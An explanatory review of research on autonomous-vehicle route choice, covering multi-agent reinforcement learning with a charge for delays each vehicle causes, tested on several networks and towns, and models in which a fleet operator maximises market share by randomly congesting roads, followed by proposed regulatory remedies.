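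The shortcut would fail at a yield sign because a driver on the priority road never has to wait. That driver's own delay is close to zero even if the car is making several others wait. Training AVs for streets like these requires a simulator that can replay the day, or another way to estimate the delay each vehicle causes.

### Ten AVs at the yield sign

*Autonomous vehicles need social awareness* tested the reward first on the yield network, where everyone does best on the shorter road even though traffic on it has to give way. The 12 human drivers stayed on that road. The ten AVs used deep Q-learning, MAPPO or *upper confidence bound* (UCB), a simple method that tracks the average reward of each route and adds a bonus for routes it has rarely tried. In one version, the reward penalized each AV only for the delays it caused other AVs, and in the other for the delays it caused all vehicles.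 The table gives average travel times in seconds after training.

| Algorithm and group | Selfish | Charged for delays to AVs | Charged for delays to everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep Q-learning, AVs | 64.1 | 56.8 | 59.2 |
| Deep Q-learning, humans | 70.3 | 50.9 | 51.7 |
| MAPPO, AVs | 62.0 | 57.8 | 57.7 |
| MAPPO, humans | 64.4 | 51.9 | 51.1 |
| UCB, AVs | 65.7 | 57.9 | 57.9 |
| UCB, humans | 65.1 | 51.7 | 51.2 |

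With deep Q-learning and a charge for delays to AVs, the average travel time for all 22 cars fell from 67.5 to 53.6 seconds, half a second above the system optimum. The results were similar when traffic varied randomly from day to day.

Human drivers benefited even when AVs were charged only for delaying other AVs. An AV on the priority road delays both AVs and human drivers on the other road, so an AV that stops delaying other AVs also stops delaying human drivers. In a town where AVs and human drivers mostly use different roads, this charge might do little for human drivers.

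AVs on the priority road slow down the shorter road, so a selfish AV has little reason to switch to the shorter road while others stay on the priority road. The charge gives it an immediate reason to switch, because every car it delays lowers its reward.

This version of the charge applies the hyperbolic tangent to each driver's delay before adding the delays up. The function leaves small numbers almost unchanged but never exceeds 1. If delays are in seconds, a 2-second delay becomes 0.96 and a 60-second delay becomes 1. The charge would then be higher for delaying three people by 2 seconds each than for delaying one person by a minute, so an AV's reward can rise while total travel time increases. The exact match between reward and total time at β = 1 therefore doesn't apply to this study.

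*Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* also prints the formula with a sign that would give an AV a higher reward for delaying others. But the paper's algorithm subtracts in the opposite order, which makes the term a penalty, and the results are consistent with a penalty.

Most of the yield-network experiments used a β of 200, chosen after trying several values on the same network. UCB learned faster as β rose. Deep Q-learning didn't work with a β of 0.3 and needed about 400 days with every other value tested. MAPPO did about as well with a β of 10 as with 100.

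A large β also increases the differences between rewards, which alone could speed up some algorithms. In UCB's standard form, for example, the bonus for rarely tried routes does not scale with the rewards, so larger reward differences make the algorithm settle on a route sooner. Multiplying the selfish reward by a large constant would show how much of UCB's gain comes from scale and how much from the information about other drivers.

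### When the charge doesn't change the equilibrium

The study also proves that the charge leaves the yield network's equilibrium unchanged. If the charge changed the equilibrium, the AVs would be solving a different problem, and learning faster would be less of an achievement.

Suppose an AV switches roads. Let d be the time this adds to its own trip and D the amount it adds to the other drivers' bounded delays. The switch lowers its reward by

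d + βD

Whatever β is, the switch is a bad idea if d and D are both positive and a good idea if both are negative. So the charge can make the difference between two roads larger, but it can't change which one is better. The proof assumes that d and D always have the same sign, which the paper calls an "aligned externality".

On the yield network, an AV that leaves the shorter road when everyone is on it has farther to drive and makes the others wait, so both numbers are positive. In the study's check of all 1,024 combinations, every β tested from 0 to 100 gave the same single equilibrium. With a negative β, which rewards AVs for delaying others, there could be several equilibria.

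But the signs often differ. In the three-car example, the detour adds 2 minutes to the AV's trip and saves the others 3.5, so a large enough β reverses the AV's choice. In the two-road city at user equilibrium, switching from A to B adds almost no time to a driver's trip and saves the others about 20 minutes, so even a very small β is enough.

In those cases the equilibrium *should* change, because selfish choices make total travel time too long. Where the proof applies, the charge can only help AVs find an equilibrium that selfish AVs would also choose if they learned well enough. The paper suggests that the proof extends easily to larger networks, but it would still require individual and social interests to agree, which they rarely do in complex networks.

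### Ten AVs in St. Arnoult

The same study also tested the reward in St. Arnoult, where the selfish equilibrium and the system optimum differ. AVs replaced ten of the 111 drivers, and each AV had three routes to choose from. The AVs learned with UCB for 300 days, with a β of 0.3, and then drove for ten test days. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a three-page abstract from the multi-agent systems conference AAMAS 2026, reports these totals, with standard deviations in brackets.

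| Total travel time (seconds) | Selfish | Charged for delays to AVs | Charged for delays to everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 111 drivers | 27,493.92 (15.55) | 27,494.81 (2.96) | 27,488.84 (0.74) |
| The ten AVs | 1,855.05 (2.55) | 1,851.31 (1.58) | 1,847.85 (3.37) |

With the charge for delays to everyone, total travel time was 5 seconds, or about 0.02%, shorter than with selfish AVs. That difference is less than a twentieth of a second per driver and a third of the standard deviation with selfish AVs, so it is not evidence of an improvement. With the charge for delays to AVs only, the total was almost a second longer than with selfish AVs.

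The AVs' combined saving of 7 seconds is larger than the standard deviations and more likely to be real. But nearly all of it comes from one AV, whose trip of almost seven minutes was 7 seconds shorter. Of the other nine, five saved time and four lost time, all by less than 3 seconds. The charge didn't help the 101 human drivers it was meant to protect, who together took about 2 seconds longer.

St. Arnoult had little congestion even in the URB tests, which had twice as many drivers. A benefit was therefore difficult to show there, because AVs that delay nobody are charged nothing.

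### Ingolstadt and Provins

In their October 2026 study, Psarou and colleagues tested the charge in busier traffic. They dropped the hyperbolic tangent, so the marginal cost was a plain sum of delays. They also replaced deep Q-learning with REINFORCE, though each AV still learned independently. In REINFORCE, a neural network outputs a probability for each route, and training makes a route more likely after good rewards and less likely after bad ones.

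The comparison is fairer than in URB because it measures the AVs against the drivers they replaced. The table shows the changes in Ingolstadt with 40% AVs, averaged over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| AVs' reward | Human trips | AV trips | All trips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish | 1.66% longer (0.19) | 3.74% shorter (0.75) | 0.50% shorter (0.41) |
| β = 0.1 | 1.06% longer (0.17) | 3.79% shorter (0.71) | 0.88% shorter (0.39) |

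On a ten-minute trip, a human driver would lose 10 seconds to selfish AVs and 6 seconds to AVs charged for the delay they cause. This difference of 0.60 percentage points is more than three times either standard deviation, so it is probably real even with only three runs. Almost two thirds of the lost time remains under the charge.

Psarou and colleagues also conclude that the AVs are better off with the charge. But the charge saves AVs only an additional 0.05 percentage points, or about a third of a second on a ten-minute trip, and the standard deviations are about 15 times as large. These results don't show that AVs gain from the charge, though there is also no sign that it lengthens their trips on average.

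Overall traffic improves by 0.38 points, slightly less than one standard deviation. Human drivers, who make up 60% of the traffic, account for 0.36 points of that improvement. If each run with the charge used the same random seed as a selfish run, comparing the runs in pairs could give a more precise result.

In Provins, selfish AVs also made human trips longer at every AV share tested. Setting β to 0.1 again reduced this increase, and the AVs' trips became slightly shorter on average. The benefit to human drivers appeared in two towns and at several AV shares, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

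Human habits stayed fixed in both towns, so some of this benefit could disappear once people adjusted.

### Why a heavier charge made traffic slower

Raising the charge further increased average travel time, although one might expect it to help at least up to β = 1, where the reward matches total travel time. When Psarou and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 0.2 in Ingolstadt, human drivers saved another 0.1 percentage points of travel time, but AVs lost 1.3. All drivers together then saved about 0.4%, slightly less than with selfish AVs. A β of 0.5 in Ingolstadt and a β of 1 in Provins also lengthened both the AVs' trips and the average trip across all drivers.

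At β = 1 in Provins, AVs and human drivers had nearly equal average travel times, partly because the AVs had become slower.

Theory predicts something quite different. In *Marginal Cost Pricing with a Fixed Error Factor in Traffic Networks*, Sharon, Boyles and colleagues (2019) prove that if every driver pays r times the correct charge, total travel time never rises as r goes from 0 to 1, is lowest at 1, and never falls as r increases further. An excessive charge can increase total travel time without limit, because drivers will take an extremely long road to avoid causing a small delay. But no value tested in Ingolstadt or Provins was above 1.

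The proof rests on a simple fact about the equilibrium. Traffic there minimises

rT + (1 − r)U

where T is total travel time and U is the quantity that selfish traffic minimises, namely the area under each road's travel-time curve up to its current traffic, added up over all roads. A larger r puts more weight on T, so the new minimum can't have a higher T than the old one. The same argument works if only the AVs pay and the human traffic on every road stays fixed, as it did on average in Ingolstadt. The fact that human drivers don't pay therefore doesn't explain the result.

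The amount of time the AVs lost also suggests that they didn't learn the behavior they were rewarded for. When β rose from 0.1 to 0.2, AVs lost roughly nine minutes for each minute that human drivers saved, though this ratio is imprecise because of rounding. An AV with a β of 0.2 should accept one extra minute of travel only if that saves the other vehicles more than five minutes.

Psarou and colleagues don't test what went wrong, so any explanation is an inference. The most likely explanation is that the charge is noisy. Removing a car changes who gets through a junction first, which can slightly lengthen or shorten the travel times of many other cars. If each of the other 1,034 drivers in Ingolstadt arrived a second earlier or later at random, their total travel time would vary by about 32 seconds. That would add 3 seconds of noise to the reward when β is 0.1, 16 seconds when it is 0.5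 and 32 seconds when it is 1. The AV's own travel time is a fairly clear signal, but the noise from a heavy charge could obscure it, leading the AV to take slow routes without helping other drivers.

The AVs could also have settled on a combination of routes that no single AV could improve by switching alone, even though several might reduce total travel time by switching together. Or many AVs might leave a congested route at the same time because each is charged for the same queue. REINFORCE could then keep them off that route permanently if they become nearly certain to choose their new routes before they learn that the old one is clear.

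Part of the problem may be in the measurement. The paper describes its results as average relative changes per vehicle. If this means that every driver's percentage counts equally, the average could rise even when total travel time falls. For example, a 30-second detour on a two-minute trip adds 25%, while a one-minute saving on a ten-minute trip subtracts only 10%. Reporting total travel times in seconds would show whether this happened.

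Two further tests would help separate the other explanations. Researchers could average each AV's marginal cost over several reruns with different random seeds and see whether a larger β then works. They could also check whether any trained AV could improve its reward by changing only its own route. The AVs haven't learned their objective if many could, and are stuck in a poor combination of routes if none could.

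These results also complicate the explanation for Csömör, where the altruistic AVs lacked an individual measure of the delay each one caused. The charge gives each AV that measure, but a full charge still made traffic slower in Provins. Such a measure may therefore be necessary but not sufficient.

### Charging only the AVs that matter most

Training 414 AVs for 10,000 days in Ingolstadt requires 4.14 million reruns. These can run in parallel because none depends on another, but Psarou calls the amount of computation a key limitation. To reduce it, she proposed calculating the charge only for AVs whose choices affect many others, and the October 2026 study tests this.

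The first step is to find those AVs. Psarou and colleagues simulated 800,000 days with many different combinations of routes. For each AV, they averaged the town's total travel time over all the days on which the AV used its first route, then did the same for its other three routes. The standard deviation of these four averages is the AV's impact score, which is high if the town's total differs a lot depending on which route the AV takes.

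The charge then applies only to the AVs with the highest scores, and the rest are selfish. The table shows the results for Ingolstadt with a β of 0.1. For methods that need a ranking, the run counts include the 800,000 days used to produce it.

| AVs that pay | Additional runs (millions) | Human trips | AVs that pay | Other AVs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1.66% longer | – | 3.74% shorter |
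| All | 4.14 | 1.06% longer | 3.79% shorter | – |
| Top 50% | 2.87 | 1.17% longer | 3.51% shorter | 4.05% shorter |
| Top 40% | 2.46 | 1.25% longer | 3.30% shorter | 4.10% shorter |
| Top 10% | 1.22 | 1.50% longer | 0.18% longer | 4.21% shorter |
| Random 10% | 0.42 | 1.60% longer | 3.45% shorter | 3.78% shorter |

Charging the top 40% saves about 40% of the runs and keeps 68% of the benefit to human drivers. Charging the top half keeps 82% but saves only about 30% of the runs. Charging only the top 10% shrinks the benefit to 0.16 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.19. That is only 0.10 points better than charging a random 10%, so three runs are too few to tell whether the ranking helps human drivers.

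The score has two weaknesses. The town's total travel time includes the AV's own trip, so an AV with one very long route among its four options gets a high score even if it never delays anyone. Leaving out the AV's own travel time would fix this. The score is also calculated from artificial combinations of routes, and a junction that is critical under those combinations may be quiet once the AVs have learned to choose routes sensibly.

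### Who pays for everyone else's shorter trip

The top 10%, about 41 AVs, end up slower than the drivers they replaced, while the other AVs save more time than they would if all the AVs were selfish. On a ten-minute trip, a charged AV arrives one second later than the driver it replaced, and an uncharged AV arrives 25 seconds sooner.

Some of this gap may not be due to the charge. The same 41 AVs may have saved less than average even when every AV was selfish, but the paper doesn't give their travel times for that case. When a random 10% are charged, the two groups should be similar, and the charged AVs save only 0.33 points less than the others, well within the standard deviation of about 0.7. But the top 10% have the most delay to avoid, so one would expect them to give up more.

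If those 41 AVs would otherwise have saved the average 3.74%, then for each minute the charged AVs give up, the other AVs save about 1.1 minutes in total and human drivers about 0.6. This estimate is rough because the differences behind it are small compared with the variation between runs. Still, a measure meant to protect human drivers may mainly help the AVs that remain selfish.

The burden also falls on the same people every day, because an AV's score depends on its trip and the routes available for it. Someone who lives behind a critical junction would keep getting the slower route. That passenger would do better with a selfish AV, so if a company let customers choose, probably few of the 10% whose cooperation matters most would volunteer. A city could require the charge for every AV, which would spread the burden but again require the 4.14 million reruns. It could also compensate the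 selected passengers or rotate the duty among AVs with high scores, but Psarou and colleagues don't test either option.

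## A fleet that maximises its market share

A fleet operator would lose customers if it kept sending them down slow roads to benefit other drivers. In *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos*, Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling (December 2025) ask how an operator would route its cars if its only goal were to have as many customers as possible. They find that it may do best by congesting a randomly chosen road each day.

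The paper presents a mathematical model with worked examples. It does not simulate traffic, and its vehicles do not learn. The examples do not specify a unit of time, so this section treats one unit as ten minutes.

### How a driver decides whether to join

Everyone in the model travels between the same two places on parallel roads, and every car has an autopilot. Each day, drivers can drive themselves and choose a road, or switch on the autopilot and let the fleet's operator choose. There is only one fleet, so its market share is also the share of AVs in traffic.

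Each driver drives alone if t is lower than γT, joins the fleet if γT is lower, and repeats yesterday's choice if the two are equal. Here t is the expected time on the road that is fastest on average, T is the average travel time the fleet offers that driver, and γ is the driver's attitude to automated driving. A driver with a γ of 0.7 finds a minute in an AV only as unpleasant as 0.7 minutes at the wheel, while a driver with a γ above 1 dislikes AVs.

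### Travel-time offers

The offer T is an average over many days, and it can differ between customers. A set of offers is *feasible* if cars can be assigned to roads each day so that every customer's long-run average matches their offer.

The average offer must therefore equal the average travel time of the fleet's actual trips. With two roads, this condition is enough as long as each offer lies between the two roads' travel times. If the roads take 10 and 20 minutes, a customer offered 13 minutes gets the faster road on 70% of days.

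With three roads, the operator may be unable to deliver the travel times it offers, even if their average matches the fleet's actual average. Suppose a quarter of the fleet takes a 10-minute road, half takes a 20-minute road and a quarter takes a 30-minute road. Offering 10 minutes to half of the customers and 30 minutes to the rest gives the right average, but the operator can't do it because only a quarter of the fleet takes the 10-minute road. Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling prove a general test for whether a set of offers is possible. For any number k of customers, the k shortest offered times must add up to at least the total of the fleet's k shortest travel times.

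Customers may need a long time to find out whether an offer is honest. Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues (2025), in *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair*, calculated schedules that rotate drivers between routes until their average times are equal. In Barcelona, the median rotation took 11 days, and 5% took more than 90 days.

### When copying human drivers is enough

Suppose traffic is at user equilibrium and every trip takes 15 minutes. If an operator sends the same number of cars down each road as before, travel times don't change. Its customers average 15 minutes, the same as if they left the fleet. Anyone with a γ below 1 prefers the fleet, and anyone with a γ of exactly 1 has no reason to leave. The operator can therefore keep the whole market without changing anyone's travel time.

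If every driver has a γ of 1, no other fixed routing can do this. Routing the fleet to achieve the system optimum would fail, even if customers took turns on the slow road. In the two-road city from earlier sections, the average trip at the optimum takes 14.8 minutes, but a customer who left the fleet could take road A every day in 12.1 minutes. Under this model, all the customers would stay only if each had a γ of 0.82 or less.

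An operator that knows its customers' attitudes can do better by giving them different offers. In one of the paper's examples, the optimum has a 20-minute road and a 25-minute road. Half the drivers have a γ of 1 and always get the faster road. The others like AVs more, with a γ of 0.8, and always get the slower road. Its 25 minutes feel like 20 to them, so nobody gains by leaving.

No fixed routing can attract a driver with a γ above 1. Even if the fleet always gave this driver the fastest road, the driver would rather take the same road without the fleet.

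### A random choice each morning

The simplest scenario with such drivers has two identical roads. Each takes 10 minutes when empty and one minute more for every 10% of drivers who use it. Drivers who are keen on AVs (γ = 0.7) make up 90% of the total, and reluctant drivers (γ = 1.3) make up the other 10%.

Suppose everyone has joined the fleet. Each morning, the operator picks one of the two roads at random, then sends all the keen customers down it and the reluctant ones down the other.

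| Driver | Travel time (minutes) | γ | Perceived time (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keen customer, always on the busy road | 19 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Reluctant customer, always on the clear road | 11 | 1.3 | 14.3 |
| Anyone who leaves the fleet | 11 or 19, average 15 | – | 15 |

No customer wants to leave the fleet, even those who dislike AVs, because the clear road changes at random from day to day. Only the operator knows in the morning which road to take, so a driver who leaves has to guess. If the clear road were the same every day, a reluctant customer could leave and drive it on their own in 11 minutes.

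Winning the last 10% of the market lengthens the average trip. Under random routing it takes 18.2 minutes, 21% longer than the 15 minutes every trip would take if the cars divided evenly. Both groups' perceived travel times are still slightly below the 15 minutes they would be without a fleet, but an even split would reduce the keen customers' perceived time from 13.3 minutes to 10.5.

The operator can also reach this position from a market with no AVs. It first copies human drivers' route choices, which attracts the keen 90%. It then sends all of these cars down one randomly chosen road, so the other drivers have to guess which road is clear. Finally, it offers those drivers a place on the clear road. Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling don't model how long these steps would take.

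The operator can win over only a limited number of reluctant drivers this way, because they fill up the clear road. By the same formulas, if more than about 15% of drivers had a γ of 1.3, some of them would always prefer to drive alone.

### The extra time an independent driver must allow

Travel times on an ordinary road usually cluster around one typical value, with occasional much longer trips. Random fleet routing creates two clusters, one near the time on an empty road and one near the time in heavy congestion. The 15-minute average is then of little use for planning, because no trip takes 15 minutes.

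The paper's appendix calculates when an independent driver should leave if each minute of lateness is twice as bad as a minute of earliness. With a 50% chance of the busy road, the driver should allow the full 19 minutes every day. That is four minutes more than with an even split, and the driver arrives eight minutes early on half of all days. Counting that wasted time, driving alone takes the equivalent of 19 minutes instead of 15.

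This happens only if bad days are common. With the same penalties, a driver should plan for the slow trip if its probability is above one third, and otherwise accept sometimes being late. Ordinary disruptions are usually less likely than that.

The model assumes that fleet customers avoid the problem, because the operator knows how long each trip will take and can pick them up at the right time. This makes leaving even less attractive, so the operator could keep someone on the clear road with a γ as high as 1.73, compared with 1.36 when only average travel time matters.

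### Harm without an intention to harm

Drivers compare the fleet with driving alone, so an operator can win them over by making driving alone worse, even though the market-share objective contains no reward for delaying anyone.

In an earlier experiment in the two-road city, Jamróz and colleagues let drivers switch between driving alone and joining the fleet. Malicious and disruptive fleets generally ended up with the largest market shares, although they weren't designed to maximise market share. Jamróz and Kucharski later proved that if a malicious operator must commit to a plan in advance on two roads, its best plan is also random, with all its cars on one road or all on the other. An observer who saw such traffic could not tell whether the operator wanted to hurt independent drivers or just recruit them. The oscillation under a malicious fleet described earlier has a different cause, since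 that fleet follows human drivers from road to road.

In the simplest scenario, travel time rises linearly with traffic, so an independent driver's average travel time is no longer than before the fleet existed, and the only harm is the uncertainty. On more realistic roads, the average rises too. For example, if 200 drivers share two roads, and each road takes 5(1 + (q/100)²) minutes when q cars use it, an even split gives 10 minutes on both. With 180 cars on one road and 20 on the other, the roads take 21.2 and 5.2 minutes, so a driver who has to guess needs 13.2 minutes on average.

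### Competition between operators

In the simplest scenario, a second operator that divided its cars evenly between the roads could offer keen drivers an average trip of 15 minutes, which would feel like 10.5. A trip on the first fleet's busy road feels like 13.3 minutes, so keen drivers should start to leave that fleet.

Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski (2026), in *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient*, simulated such competition, with less reassuring results. One or two fleets competed for 200 drivers over 300 days on the two roads with the formula above. Drivers' attitudes followed a bell curve, and about one driver in nine disliked any given fleet. A single fleet gained more customers by randomising than by splitting its cars evenly, but average travel time rose and varied more. Results with two fleets were mixed, though a fleet that always split its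 cars evenly could not compete with one that randomised.

Some of this advantage may come from how the simulation models trust. Drivers judge a fleet by the average ratio of promised to actual travel time. By this rule, alternating trips of 10 and 20 minutes count as about 13.3 minutes instead of 15, so drivers underestimate how long variable trips take on average, but they judge driving alone by ordinary averages. The randomising fleets also promised half of the best achievable average time, while the evenly splitting fleet promised 80% of it. Repeating the comparison with equal promises and ordinary averages would show how much of the advantage comes from randomising itself.

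Competition can also make traffic less efficient even when no operator is trying to gain customers. Wang and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games*, model rival navigation platforms with fixed customers, each trying to minimise its own customers' travel time. Their example is a Braess network, where routes share roads. When customers follow every recommendation, two equal platforms come close to the system optimum, but travel time is about 5.6% above the optimum with four platforms and 11.1% with eight. Each platform ignores the delay it causes to other platforms' customers, who make up a larger share of all customers when there are more platforms. Wang and Anastasopoulos caution that one network doesn't establish a general pattern.

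### What independent drivers can find out

Random routing works only if independent drivers don't know which road is clear. If they all knew, anyone could leave the fleet and get an 11-minute trip. Even keen customers on the busy road would leave, since their trip feels like 13.3 minutes.

Even a poor forecast of which road will be clear could make it worthwhile for customers to leave the fleet. In the simplest scenario, reluctant customers would gain by leaving if they could guess the clear road correctly on more than about 59% of mornings, and keen customers on more than 71%. A navigation app might reach that accuracy once the first cars were on the road, but it would be less useful to people who set off early, before any congestion has formed. The operator would also have to keep each morning's choice of road secret, although thousands of its customers could see which way their cars were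 going.

### From two parallel roads to a city

Parallel roads make the operator's task easier. If both routes cross the same bridge, every car uses it, so the operator can't offer anyone a clear route. Traffic between other places would also reduce the difference between the busy road and the clear one. Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling leave the study of routes that share roads to future work.

The follow-up includes a first test in SUMO, with 150 cars on two identical roads that end in stop signs. A randomising fleet again gained a larger market share than one that split evenly between the roads. Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski take this as a sign that their results will probably carry over to real traffic. But the test changes only how travel times arise and keeps the layout of two separate, identical roads, so it provides little evidence about a whole city.

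*Deterministic Stackelberg Strategies in Robotaxi Assignment Games* (2026) calls randomised strategies "operationally non-viable" for real fleets, partly because a company couldn't position its vehicles in advance. However, the paper is about matching cars to passengers, which involves millions of possible combinations. Choosing between two routing patterns for privately owned cars would be much simpler.

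The model also assumes a market that doesn't exist yet, in which most cars can drive themselves and people can join a fleet instantly and easily. If joining meant buying a new car or signing a six-month contract, a few slow morning commutes would be less likely to persuade anyone to join. *A Markovian Traffic Equilibrium Model for Ride-Hailing* (2026) notes that ride-hailing, including robotaxis, typically makes up only a single-digit percentage of traffic, though more in some city centres. A fleet that small could not congest one of two main roads at will.

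Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling acknowledge that an operator would have to estimate drivers' attitudes and could get them wrong, and that their model of human behaviour may not be accurate enough. They still see strong evidence that collective routing in an unregulated market could harm society. Their examples show that the incentive can exist, but not how often real cities would meet the conditions for it.

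One remedy is to change what operators earn money for. In the follow-up, a city pays them from traffic taxes according to

(1 − μ) × market share + μ × (best possible average time / actual average time)

When μ = 0, only market share counts, and randomising is the best strategy. When μ is about 0.5, splitting the cars evenly becomes competitive, because the longer trips caused by randomising roughly cancel an operator's gain from additional customers. The average travel time covers all drivers, so an operator also loses money when its rival randomises. A company funded by subscriptions would have no such reason to stop randomising unless the city added a charge or subsidy.
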